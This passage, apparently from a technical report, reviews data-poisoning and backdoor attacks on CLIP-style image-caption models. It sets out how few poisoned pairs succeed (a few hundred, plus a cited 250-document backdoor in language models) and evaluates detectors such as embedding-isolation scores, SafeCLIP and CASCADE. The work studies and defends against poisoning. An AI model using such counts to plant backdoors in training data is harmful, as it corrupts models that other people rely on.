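| Huang and colleagues | About 230 | 2.3 million | 0.01% | 100% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.26% |
| Yang and colleagues | 150 | 1 million | 0.015% | 78% |
| Yang and colleagues | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | About 40% |

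The last two rows are evidence against the idea that the share of poisoned pairs matters most. The smaller sample had six times the poisoning rate of the larger one but only about half the ASR. It also had fewer poisoned pairs, which fits the idea that their number matters more. However, the smaller model had seen much less data, and Yang and colleagues used different batch sizes and numbers of epochs for the two. They think smaller datasets are easier to attack, and say that their million-pair sample gave higher success rates than Carlini and Terzis got on the full CC3M. But that compares two groups' training runs, and the table shows how much these can differ.

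With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, Carlini and Terzis got an attack success rate of 50%, while Bansal and colleagues got 98.1%. Bansal's group trained for 64 epochs instead of 30, in batches of 128 instead of 1,024, and with a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the network). They also wrote captions like those used in the test, whereas Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the dataset. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

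The image encoder also affects how easily a model can be poisoned. Carlini and Terzis never succeeded in backdooring a model with 1 million parameters, but they sometimes succeeded with 5 million and consistently did with 30 million. When Huang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a newer type of image encoder, they used a rate of 0.1% for the patch, or about 2,300 pairs. They chose this rate by searching in coarse steps for the lowest one that worked reliably. A count such as 300 is therefore specific to a model and the way it was trained.

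Bansal and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed at 1,500. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.73% with 500,000 pairs, 98.85% with 1.5 million and 99.94% with 3 million. This is consistent with the ASR depending on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the dataset. But 1,500 is so far above what the attack needs that the ASR would probably have stayed high even if the share mattered.

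Carlini and Terzis's targeted poisoning succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned pairs in CC3M's 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 in YFCC15M's 15 million. Both datasets had one poisoned pair per million, so the share of poisoned pairs can't alone explain the difference. Neither can the number, because the attack with more poisoned pairs succeeded less often. The two datasets also come from different sources, which may have affected the result.

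The best evidence on how many poisoned examples are needed comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model's output useless when a trigger appears. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The larger models trained on far more text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. These models learn to predict text, not to match images with captions, so the finding may not carry over to CLIP.

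The direct evidence for contrastive models is thin, consisting mainly of one experiment with 8 models per setting and at most 3 million pairs. It makes it unlikely that an attack's success depends only on the share of pairs that are poisoned, at least for patch backdoors. Huang and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for the patch on the larger CC12M, but they kept the rate at 0.01%, or about 1,200 poisoned pairs, so their result doesn't show whether fewer would work. A careful defender should assume that a few hundred might be enough there too. If so, tests at a fixed rate of 0.01% on CC12M give the detector several times as many poisoned pairs to find as a real attacker would need.

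### Two sources at the same size

Comparisons between whole datasets mix up the effects of size and source. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *ToxicTextCLIP* by training one CLIP model on a million pairs from CC3M and another on a million from YFCC15M. They altered only the captions.

The goal of one attack was to make the model misclassify 24 chosen images. In the other two, the trigger was a word or a sentence in a text search, and the goal was to make the search return pictures of boats. For these two, the measure was Hit@1, how often the top result was from the target category. The table compares the three attacks with simpler versions, all without any defence.

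| Attack | Measure | Version | CC3M sample | YFCC15M sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | ASR | Yao and colleagues | 95.83% | 91.67% |
| Single image | ASR | Simpler | 62.50% | 66.67% |
| Trigger word | Hit@1 | Yao and colleagues | 92.66% | 70.62% |
| Trigger word | Hit@1 | Simpler | 72.13% | 50.47% |
| Trigger sentence | Hit@1 | Yao and colleagues | 98.68% | 79.10% |
| Trigger sentence | Hit@1 | Simpler | 64.41% | 67.04% |

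Yao and colleagues attribute the lower results on YFCC15M to noisier data, in which more captions fit their images badly. They suggest that noise makes it harder for the model to form any association, including a false one. They also needed more poisoned pairs on YFCC15M to get similar results. For the trigger word and sentence, 50 to 75 pairs were enough on CC3M to put a boat among the top five results more than 80% of the time, but YFCC15M took 75 to 250.

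The results only partly support this explanation, though it is plausible because Google checked CC3M's images against their captions and nobody did so for YFCC15M. For single images, the difference between 95.83% and 91.67% could easily be chance, since it is 23 successes against 22. The simpler versions of the single-image and trigger-sentence attacks did slightly better on YFCC15M, but noise should have weakened them too if it generally protected a model. Only the trigger word was clearly less effective on YFCC15M in both versions.

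The large drop with the trigger sentence may have another explanation. Yao and colleagues based their poisoned captions on text from CC12M, which uses alt text, as CC3M does. Alt text may blend in less well with the titles and descriptions that Flickr users write. The YFCC15M model may also have been worse at everything. Without poisoning, its clean accuracy was 11.01%, compared with 33.43% for the CC3M model. However, Yao and colleagues measured both on CC3M's validation images, which gives the CC3M model an advantage.

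In a further test, they increased the size of each dataset while keeping the poisoning rate fixed. Attack success rose quickly at first and then levelled off. They take this as evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters, and if only their share mattered, success should have stayed constant. But the model was also getting more clean data, which probably made it better at learning associations of every kind.

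### The birthday cake in CC3M

If repetition is enough to create a backdoor, ordinary web data might create one without an attacker. Huang and colleagues think they found an example in the unpoisoned CC3M dataset, where their detector ranked a set of near-identical pictures among the most isolated. These pictures share the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." This combination occurs 798 times, or in about 0.03% of the pairs.

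The caption describes the pictures correctly, so the model is right to associate them. This association would be a backdoor only if adding the cake pattern to a photo of something else made the model ignore the rest of the photo. That is plausible because there are 798 repetitions, more than twice the 300 poisoned pairs in the patch experiments.

To test it, Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, a method for finding backdoors in ordinary classifiers. It searches for a pattern that makes a trained model match almost any photo to a chosen caption. The pattern Δ covers a photo x to the extent that a mask m allows:

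$$
x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x
$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the photo, and where it is 0, the photo is unchanged. Over 250 steps, the search adjusts the pattern and the mask to bring the covered photos close to the caption. A penalty keeps the mask small, because a cake covering the whole photo would match the caption even in a model that hadn't been poisoned.

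The search recovered a cake-like pattern from two models. Adding the pattern to ImageNet photos gave an attack success rate of 92.38% on the CLIP model that Huang and colleagues had trained on CC3M, and 98.92% on a model trained on CC12M and released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project. ImageNet has no category for birthday cakes, so the caption presumably served as an extra category.

Such a search might find a pattern for any caption, whether or not the model has a backdoor. To test this, Huang and colleagues ran it twice on a caption they had no reason to suspect, "a photo of great white shark". The patterns reached an ASR of only 45.37% and 13.09%, so the researchers concluded that the cake was very likely a real trigger.

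But the cake search had a large head start. Its pattern began as one of the cake pictures, and its mask was 1 everywhere, so the pattern covered the entire photo. The search started with an image that already matched the caption and only had to shrink the covered area without losing the match. The shark searches started with random values and had to find something shark-like in the same 250 steps. They might have done much better if they had started with a photo of a shark. The two shark runs also differ by 32 percentage points, so a single cake run on each model is weak evidence.

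The result on the second model is of limited use because Huang and colleagues counted the cake pictures in CC3M, not in CC12M. Google collected both datasets in much the same way, so CC12M may well contain many of them too. But without a count, the higher ASR could also mean that the search works on any good model when it starts from a matching picture.

The experiment shows that both models respond to a cake pattern, often strongly enough to override the rest of a photo, but not that the 798 repetitions are the cause. Starting the cake search from random values, or the shark search from a shark photo, would make the comparison fairer. Removing the 798 pairs, retraining the model and repeating the cake search would be a more decisive test. If the ASR stayed near 92%, the repetitions could not be the cause.

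## Detecting poisoned images by how isolated their embeddings are

Huang and colleagues found the birthday cakes while testing a detector for deliberate poison. The detector measures how far each image's embedding is from those around it, because a poisoned image's embedding tends to have no close neighbours. It doesn't search for patches or check whether a caption fits its image.

### From a trained model to a ranking

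The procedure has five steps:

1. Train CLIP on the suspect dataset in the usual way, with any poison still in it.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and embed them with that model.
3. For each image in the batch, find the 16 nearest embeddings.
4. Turn the distances into a score.
5. Repeat until every image has a score, then rank the whole dataset.

The first step has to create the backdoored model that the defender wants to avoid, because poisoned photos stand out only after training has moved their embeddings. A model that has never learned the trigger would embed a patched photo of a dog close to other photos of dogs.

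In the published algorithm, an image's possible neighbours include caption embeddings as well as image embeddings. The example in the code's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, passes only images to the detector. Both versions score images and give an image's own caption no special role.

Searching within a batch greatly reduces the number of distance calculations. Comparing all 2.3 million images in Huang and colleagues' copy of CC3M with one another would take about 5.3 trillion, while comparing each image with a batch of 2,048 takes about 4.7 billion.

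### Four measures of isolation

The simplest score is k-dist, the distance from an image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues use k = 16. A small example uses k = 2, with four clean images, A to D, and one poisoned image, P, placed along a line. Real embeddings have 1,024 numbers instead of one, but the calculation is the same.

| Image | Position | Two nearest neighbours (distance) | k-dist | SLOF |
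|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B (1), C (2) | 2 | (2/1 + 2/1) / 2 = 2 |
| B | 1 | A (1), C (1) | 1 | (1/2 + 1/1) / 2 = 0.75 |
| C | 2 | B (1), D (1) | 1 | (1/1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75 |
| D | 3 | C (1), B (2) | 2 | (2/1 + 2/1) / 2 = 2 |
| P | 8 | D (5), C (6) | 6 | (6/2 + 6/1) / 2 = 4.5 |

P has the highest k-dist, but a clean image can also have a high one if its subject is rare or varied. Four clean images spaced six times as far apart as A to D would have k-dists of 12, 6, 6 and 12, all at least as high as P's.

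The last column avoids this problem. SLOF, the simplified local outlier factor, divides an image's k-dist by the k-dist of each of its neighbours and averages the results:

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}
$$

Here NN_k(q) is the set of q's k nearest neighbours. P's neighbours are D and C, whose k-dists are 2 and 1, so the two ratios are 3 and 6. The widely spaced group would get the same SLOF scores as A to D, because multiplying all the distances by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged.

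LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many of them, while in a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many. The exponent is 2 for the sheet and 3 for the block, and LID estimates it around a single point:

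$$
\mathrm{LID}_k(q) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \log\frac{d(q,o)}{k\text{-dist}(q)}\right)^{-1}
$$

where d(q, o) is the distance between q and o. P's neighbours are at distances 5 and 6, so the logarithms are −0.18 and 0, their average is −0.09, and the LID is about 11. A's neighbours are at 1 and 2, which gives a LID of 2.9. An isolated image gets a high LID because its neighbours are all about equally far away.

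DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection) combines SLOF and LID. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, point out that SLOF is a comparison of densities that leaves out the dimension. If q's k-dist is twice its neighbour's, the points around q are half as dense on a line, but a quarter as dense on a sheet and about a thousandth as dense in ten dimensions. SLOF gives 2 in every case, as if the data always lay on a line. DAO raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's LID:

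$$
\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}_k(o)}
$$

This should help most when the dimension varies within a dataset. Anderberg and colleagues generated 480 datasets with two clusters each, one with dimension 8 and the other with a dimension between 2 and 32. DAO and SLOF did equally well when both clusters had dimension 8, but SLOF fell behind DAO as the difference between the two dimensions grew.

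### Why a small batch makes the poison stand out

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 images contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch. The trigger dominates its embedding, so a patched photo of a dog lies away from the clean photos of dogs, and the batch usually has no other patched photos for it to be near.

In the small example, adding two more poisoned images at positions 9 and 10 would hide all three. Their k-dists would be 2, 1 and 2, no higher than those of the clean images. Raising k to 3 would expose them again, because each poisoned image's third-nearest neighbour would have to be clean. Their k-dists would then be 5, 6 and 7, against 2 or 3 for the clean images. By this argument, k = 16 should work as long as a batch has no more than about 16 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.8%. With k = 256, the limit would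 be 12.5%.

The results for LID on targeted poisoning fit this argument. All the poisoned images are copies of one picture, so if a batch contains a second copy, the distance between the two is zero and the LID drops to zero. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance that a batch contains no second copy is about 81%. If LID ranks the poisoned images without a second copy near the top and the rest at the bottom, its AUC should be about 81%. Huang and colleagues report 80.69% on CC12M and 81.83% on RedCaps. The other three measures depend on the 16th neighbour, so a second copy hardly affects them, and they score above 99% on both datasets.

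The argument also explains how 798 near-identical birthday cakes could rank among the most isolated pictures in CC3M. They make up 0.03% of the dataset, so a batch contains 0.6 of them on average. In a search of the whole dataset, each cake would have hundreds of close neighbours and would look ordinary. Huang and colleagues sample batches to save time and regard them as a good enough substitute for the full dataset, but sampling probably detects this kind of poison better than a full search would.

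They also varied the poisoning rate for the patch backdoor on CC3M. The table shows each measure's AUC as a percentage. The second column is calculated from the batch size.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch | k-dist | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75 | 99.86 | 99.86 | 99.29 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 69.82 |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.29 |
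| 5% | 102 | 100.00 | 99.87 | 99.66 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39 | 63.00 | 64.88 | 1.18 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 0.00 |

The bottom two rows fit the counting argument. With 205 poisoned images in the batch, 16 neighbours are too few and 256 are enough. The LID results are also roughly as expected, and at high poisoning rates LID ranks almost every poisoned image below almost every clean one.

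But the number of poisoned images in a batch can't be the whole explanation. If it were, k-dist, SLOF and DAO would have started to fail at a 1% poisoning rate, where a batch has about 20 poisoned images, and done badly at 5%. SLOF's AUC at 5% is still 99.87%, although each poisoned image has about a hundred others in its batch.

The poisoned images may gather in one region but still be farther apart than clean images usually are. The detectors use straight-line distance, not the angle between embeddings, and the k-dist scores on CC3M run from about 20 to well over 100. Embeddings scaled to length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the detectors evidently take length into account. Two embeddings of length 100 with a similarity of 0.78, the figure Carlini and Terzis found for patched images, would be 66 apart. If a trigger makes embeddings longer, those of patched images could point in much the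 same direction and still have high k-dists.

That would explain the results for k-dist but not for SLOF. If all 16 neighbours of a poisoned image were poisoned too, and equally spread out, the ratios would be close to 1, as they are for many clean images. Some of the neighbours at 5% are therefore probably clean. Counting the poisoned images among the 16 neighbours at each rate would settle this. Another useful test would keep one trained model and change only the number of poisoned images in the batch, because a higher poisoning rate also gives the model more chances to learn the trigger. Those extra chances may be why the AUC of the three measures rises slightly between 0.01% and 0.1%.

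*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports the opposite pattern in SimCLR, which learns from images without captions. In experiments on the small images of CIFAR-10, images with the trigger formed a much tighter cluster than any category of clean images. The paper's filter removes the densest clusters, whereas Huang and colleagues look for the sparsest neighbourhoods. At a poisoning rate of 1%, one version of the filter caught 96.6% of the poisoned images and flagged 10.2% of the clean ones.

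The two findings need not conflict. The SimCLR filter searched the whole training set, which contains 500 poisoned images at a 1% poisoning rate, so a poisoned image had many others close to it. The same images might look isolated in a small random sample. But a defender who applied the rule from one setting to the other without changing the search would probably remove the wrong images.

For the same reason, the documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms warns that the code assumes a batch has the same poisoning rate as the full dataset. If someone had already collected suspicious images and scored them together, the poisoned ones could make one another look less isolated. For such cases, the documentation suggests comparing the images with a small set known to be clean, which a defender would first have to obtain.

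Huang and colleagues keep k = 16 as their default because poisoning more than 5% of a web-scale dataset would be extremely expensive. They also find that changing k between 16 and 256 has little effect on k-dist, SLOF and DAO at the usual low poisoning rates, so a defender who is unsure of the rate would lose little by choosing 256. The choice matters more for the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning, where a few hundred poisoned pairs could be several per cent of the total.

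Detection got no worse when tested against an attacker who knows the method and tries to make poisoned images look less isolated. However, the test covered only one such strategy, with one trigger at one poisoning rate. The strategy also required control of the training process, which an attacker who can only alter data does not have.

### Older detectors without class labels

For comparison, Huang and colleagues adapted several older detectors to CLIP. Two came from research on ordinary classifiers, where each training image has one of a fixed set of labels.

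*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) detects poisoned images by how quickly a classifier learns them. A patch that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than the appearance of a dog, so the loss on poisoned images falls early. The method exaggerates the difference in loss between poisoned and clean images by pushing any loss that drops below a threshold back up to it, then sets aside the images with the lowest losses.

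CLIP has no single label to learn, because the poisoned images have various captions, and its loss also depends on which other pairs are in the batch. Yang and colleagues' similarity curves showed that CLIP learns poisoned pairs more slowly than clean ones early in training, so a low loss at that stage is not a sign of poison. In the SimCLR experiments, the losses of poisoned and clean images fell at about the same pace.

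*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) introduced Cognitive Distillation, which searches for the smallest part of an image that gives the same model output as the whole. For a poisoned image in a backdoored classifier, this part is often just the trigger, so an unusually small part is suspicious. In CLIP, the part must preserve an entire embedding rather than a single label, and Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images needed a larger part than clean ones. They therefore reversed the rule, which they could do because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender who followed the original rule would have removed clean images first.

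An isolation forest is a general method for finding outliers without labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random values, and an unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits. Huang and colleagues averaged across 100 such sequences of splits, called trees. Unlike SLOF, the method doesn't compare a point with its immediate neighbours.

### Results on CC3M

With a ResNet-50 image encoder, DAO has an AUC of 99.86% against the patch backdoor and 97.06% against the clean-label attack. SLOF's results are almost the same. The next table shows the false positive rate at 95% recall, in per cent, which distinguishes the detectors more clearly than AUC does. The poisoning rate is 0.01% for the patch and for targeted poisoning, 0.07% for the clean-label attack and 0.1% for the others.

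| Attack | *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | Cognitive Distillation | Isolation forest | k-dist | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.48 | 13.67 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Clean-label patch | 87.06 | 95.55 | 23.83 | 12.75 | 11.23 | 11.45 |
| Photo filter | 87.81 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Warping | 89.78 | 1.88 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Blended picture | 90.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
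| Periodic signal | 92.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Three triggers, one target | 94.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 93.08 | 25.85 | 6.42 | 5.85 | 4.36 | 4.30 |
| Targeted poisoning | 89.25 | 0.01 | 9.46 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Early loss is useless here, as expected, but the other two older methods do quite well. Cognitive Distillation matches or slightly beats the neighbour-based scores on the photo filter, the blended picture and targeted poisoning, but only if one already knows to reverse its rule. The isolation forest is nearly as good as k-dist on most triggers. The main advantage of the neighbour-based scores is that they work on almost everything in the table, including targeted poisoning.

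The clean-label attack is the main exception. A patched photo of a banana with a caption about bananas belongs near clean photos of bananas, so training is less likely to give it an isolated embedding.

DAO's correction for dimension hardly matters on CC3M, where its results differ from SLOF's by at most 0.22 percentage points in any row. Even k-dist, the simplest of the measures, is about as good except on the clean-label attack and on several targets.

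### A different image encoder

Every embedding-based detector depends on the encoder that produced the embeddings. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. DAO's AUC fell to 95.27% on the patch, even though the poisoning rate was ten times as high as for the ResNet-50. On the clean-label attack, it fell to 70.82%. The false positive rates at 95% recall were much higher.

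| Attack | ASR | Isolation forest | k-dist | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (0.1%) | 99.8 | 48.78 | 6.23 | 22.91 | 30.33 |
| Clean-label patch | 19.0 | 92.92 | 84.17 | 79.08 | 79.76 |
| Photo filter | 41.4 | 34.64 | 1.23 | 12.77 | 20.04 |
| Warping | 12.2 | 44.67 | 4.83 | 22.06 | 32.54 |
| Blended picture | 95.8 | 42.71 | 0.07 | 62.72 | 71.68 |
| Periodic signal | 82.9 | 42.00 | 0.15 | 13.00 | 23.89 |
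| Three triggers, one target | 28.5 | 53.58 | 28.40 | 21.60 | 20.80 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 36.2 | 79.04 | 68.86 | 56.07 | 55.10 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0 | 0.05 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 6.82 |

DAO flags 30.33% of clean images when the trigger is the patch. In a dataset of 2.3 million images, that means flagging about 700,000 clean images to catch nearly 2,200 poisoned ones. k-dist flags about 143,000 clean images, which is still a lot.

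The poor detection result on the clean-label attack is less worrying because the attack succeeded only 19.0% of the time. The model had barely learned the trigger, so a detector that relies on the effects of learning had little to find. Weak learning doesn't explain the other rows, though. The blended-picture attack succeeded 95.8% of the time, but DAO still flagged 71.68% of clean images to find it. Warping hardly worked as an attack, yet k-dist detected it fairly well.

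The best measure also depends on the encoder. With ResNet-50, DAO and k-dist both flagged 0.03% of clean images when tested against the blended picture. With the vision transformer, k-dist flagged 0.07% and DAO flagged 71.68%. But SLOF and DAO do better than k-dist when there are several triggers. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell from the suspect data which measure to use, even without moving to a different dataset.

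### The cost of scoring and of training first

Isolation scores are quick to compute. Huang and colleagues report that k-dist, SLOF, DAO and LID each take about 0.2 hours (less than 15 minutes) to score CC3M on four Nvidia A100s, a type of GPU common in data centres. On the same hardware, the isolation forest takes 0.3 hours and Anti-Backdoor Learning's early-loss score takes 4.1. Cognitive Distillation takes 11.2 hours because it runs a separate 100-step search for every image.

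These times don't include training the model that supplies the embeddings, which takes roughly 100 GPU-hours for CC3M and 400 for CC12M. Scoring CC3M takes fifteen minutes on four GPUs, or one GPU-hour, so it adds only about 1% to the compute for someone who was going to train CLIP on that dataset anyway. But if the detector finds poison, the defender has to train a second model on the remaining data. And someone who only wants to check a dataset before passing it on has to train a model just to get the scores.

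### Scoring without training on the suspect data

Embedding the images with a pretrained CLIP model would take much less computation, but the detector may not work at all that way. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Huang and colleagues' detector against 19 attacks to compare it with their own filter, which uses pretrained encoders and runs before training. On the patch backdoor, the detector caught 4.8% of the poisoned images and flagged 4.95% of the clean ones, which is no better than picking images at random. On targeted poisoning, it flagged nothing. Averaged over the 19 attacks, it caught 7.41% of the poisoned images.

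This is far from an AUC of 99.86%. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues gave the detector embeddings from a model that had not trained on the poison. Such a model embeds an image of a dog with a patch in the corner much like any other dog image, so the embedding has many close neighbours. Differences in datasets, poisoning rates or thresholds could also have contributed. Running the detector twice on the same poisoned copy of CC3M, once with a model trained on that copy and once with a ready-made model, would show how much of the gap comes from the missing training step.

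## Detecting poisoned pairs by whether image and caption agree

Before training a model, a defender can use a ready-made CLIP model to check whether each image matches its caption, although CLIP is little use for isolation scores. If a patched photo of a dog has a caption about bananas, the two embeddings should be far apart.

### Similarity filtering

The simplest version uses a ready-made CLIP model to measure how well each image matches its caption and removes the worst matches. In the Flickr-PASCAL experiment in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, the attacker wanted text searches for sheep to return pictures of aeroplanes. The first aeroplane appeared at about rank 2 on average in the poisoned model's results and at rank 49 after filtering, close to rank 51 for a model trained on clean data.

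But people wrote the Flickr-PASCAL captions to describe the photos, and alt text is much less reliable. Raters judged 90.3% of a CC3M sample good, which suggests that about 320,000 of its captions are not. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that is nearly 1,000 poor captions for every poisoned pair. Most of them probably fit their images better than a banana caption fits a photo of a dog, but if one in a thousand is equally bad, the lowest-scoring pairs will include about as many clean ones as poisoned ones.

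*VDC* (2023) treats mislabelled and poisoned images as the same problem. A language model writes questions based on an image's label, a second model that can see the image answers them, and the method checks whether the answers fit the label. This is suitable for removing both kinds of image, but it can't distinguish an attack from an accidental mislabelling.

The difficulty with a plain filter is choosing the similarity threshold. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.35 on web data and got the best captioning model with 0.3. The clean pairs in Flickr-PASCAL have similarities around 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably remove most of them. The two experiments used different versions of CLIP, which may explain part of the difference, but a defender who borrows a published threshold would face the same problem.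 *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies a related statistical problem that matters later in this report.

Chen, Li and colleagues measured the overlap between clean and poisoned pairs on CC3M in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026). Against the patch backdoor, similarity filtering had an AUC of 99.64%, but catching every poisoned pair required flagging 34.11% of the clean ones.

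### How SafeCLIP selects safe pairs

SafeCLIP, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains its own model on the suspect data, in an order meant to teach it the clean matches first:

1. For five epochs, the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on captions. A patched dog ends up near other dogs and a banana caption near other banana captions, with nothing to link the two.
2. For one epoch, the encoders train together with the usual CLIP loss, but at a learning rate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the normal one. This is enough to link large groups, such as dog photos and dog captions, but has little effect on a few odd pairs.
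3. A Gaussian mixture model fits two bell curves to the similarities of all the pairs. If a pair has a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the curve with the higher mean, SafeCLIP calls it safe. It calls the rest risky.

During the first step, the encoder could still group patched photos together because they share a patch. To discourage this, SafeCLIP trains the encoder to match each image with its nearest neighbour in a random pool, instead of with an altered copy of itself.

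Omitting the joint epoch or adding a second one let more poisoned pairs into the safe set. With the standard settings, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up there. This rose to 12.28% without the joint epoch, because the model had not learned which captions belonged to which images, and to 6.8% with a second joint epoch.

| Setting | Chosen value | Other values tried | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|
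| Separate epochs | 5 | 1, 10 | Not stated |
| Joint epochs | 1 | 0, 2 | Not stated |
| Low learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001, 0.00005 | Three datasets |
| Probability threshold | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.95 | Million-pair CC3M sample, COCO, Visual Genome |

All these comparisons used targeted poisoning at a rate of 0.05%, so Yang and colleagues did not tune the settings on backdoors. The attack success rate was zero at every learning rate tested. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 shrank the safe set from 11.4% to 5.8% of the CC3M sample, from 10.3% to 0.7% of COCO, and from 7.2% to 0.0% of Visual Genome.

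The safe set also makes up a larger share of larger datasets, rising from 6.25% of a 100,000-pair sample of CC3M to 17.79% of the full dataset. Its poisoning rate rose from 0.000375% for a million pairs to 0.000606% for the full CC3M, although Yang and colleagues say that the safe set gets cleaner as the dataset grows. Even at the higher rate, the safe set contained only three or four of the more than 1,600 poisoned pairs.

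Huang and colleagues re-ran the selection step on CC3M with the original settings and got much weaker results. The AUC was 83.42% for the patch, 81.71% for targeted poisoning, 46.93% for the clean-label attack and 46.37% for the photo filter. These figures don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because the AUC measures the ranking of the whole dataset, while SafeCLIP only has to keep poison out of the top fifth or so. If every poisoned pair ranked just below the safe set, the AUC would be under 20% even though the safe set was clean. But a defender who wants to delete the poison and keep everything else needs a good ranking of the whole dataset. The clean-label result is unsurprising because those captions fit their images, but the photo filter's captions don't, so its low AUC is harder to explain.

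### CASCADE's first stage

Chen and colleagues designed CASCADE to deal with the overlap that defeats a plain filter. It uses pretrained encoders and has two stages.

Some images have a low similarity to any caption, however accurate, so the first stage estimates what similarity to expect for each image. A small network from ClipCap, a program that writes captions, turns the image's embedding x into a predicted text embedding t̂. CASCADE then compares the image's similarity to this prediction with its similarity to the real caption t:

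$$
\Delta = \left|\mathrm{sim}(x,\hat t) - \mathrm{sim}(x,t)\right|
$$

Chen and colleagues call Δ the consistency score, although a high value means that image and caption disagree. Some invented numbers show the advantage over similarity alone:

| Pair | Similarity to prediction | Similarity to caption | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo, dog caption | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Blurred sculpture, correct caption | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
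| Patched dog photo, banana caption | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

A plain filter would find the sculpture almost as suspicious as the poisoned dog, while Δ separates them clearly.

CASCADE fits three bell curves to the Δ values of the whole dataset. It accepts as clean any pair with a probability above 0.8 of belonging to the curve with the lowest mean. It marks the 100 pairs with the highest Δ as suspected poison and sends the rest to the second stage.

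### A p-value for each undecided pair

The second stage uses only captions. Captions in a backdoor attack usually name the same target, so their embeddings lie close together. CASCADE scores each caption as one minus its average similarity to the 100 suspected captions, so a higher score means the caption is less like the suspected poison. It scores each of those 100 against the other 99.

It then calculates a conformal p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe such values as a way to test whether a new item comes from the same distribution as a reference set. Usually the reference set is normal data and a low p-value is a warning. In CASCADE the reference set is suspected poison, so a low p-value clears the pair:

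$$
p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}}{101}
$$

Here α is the candidate's score, and the count is the number of suspected captions whose scores α_i are at least as high.

Suppose the suspected captions are about bananas and the candidate is "an old stone church". If its average similarity to them is 0.45, its score is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If two of the 100 suspected captions score 0.55 or more, p is 3/101, or 0.03. At a cut-off of 0.05, CASCADE accepts the pair as clean. For "bananas on a market stall", the average similarity might be 0.80 and the score 0.20. If 70 suspected captions score 0.20 or more, p is 71/101, or 0.70, and the pair stays flagged.

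### Results on CC3M

Chen and colleagues tested nine attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The table gives percentages for five of them and the average for all nine. Its false positive rates are for 100% recall, a stricter standard than 95%.

| Attack | Similarity filter: AUC | Similarity filter: FPR | CASCADE: AUC | CASCADE: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.64 | 34.11 | 99.99 | 3.54 |
| Blended picture | 99.48 | 29.11 | 99.99 | 3.20 |
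| Warping | 99.36 | 49.01 | 99.99 | 3.63 |
| Clean-label | 78.64 | 40.26 | 94.53 | 11.51 |
| BadCLIP (trigger optimised against CLIP) | 90.10 | 64.77 | 93.58 | 15.44 |
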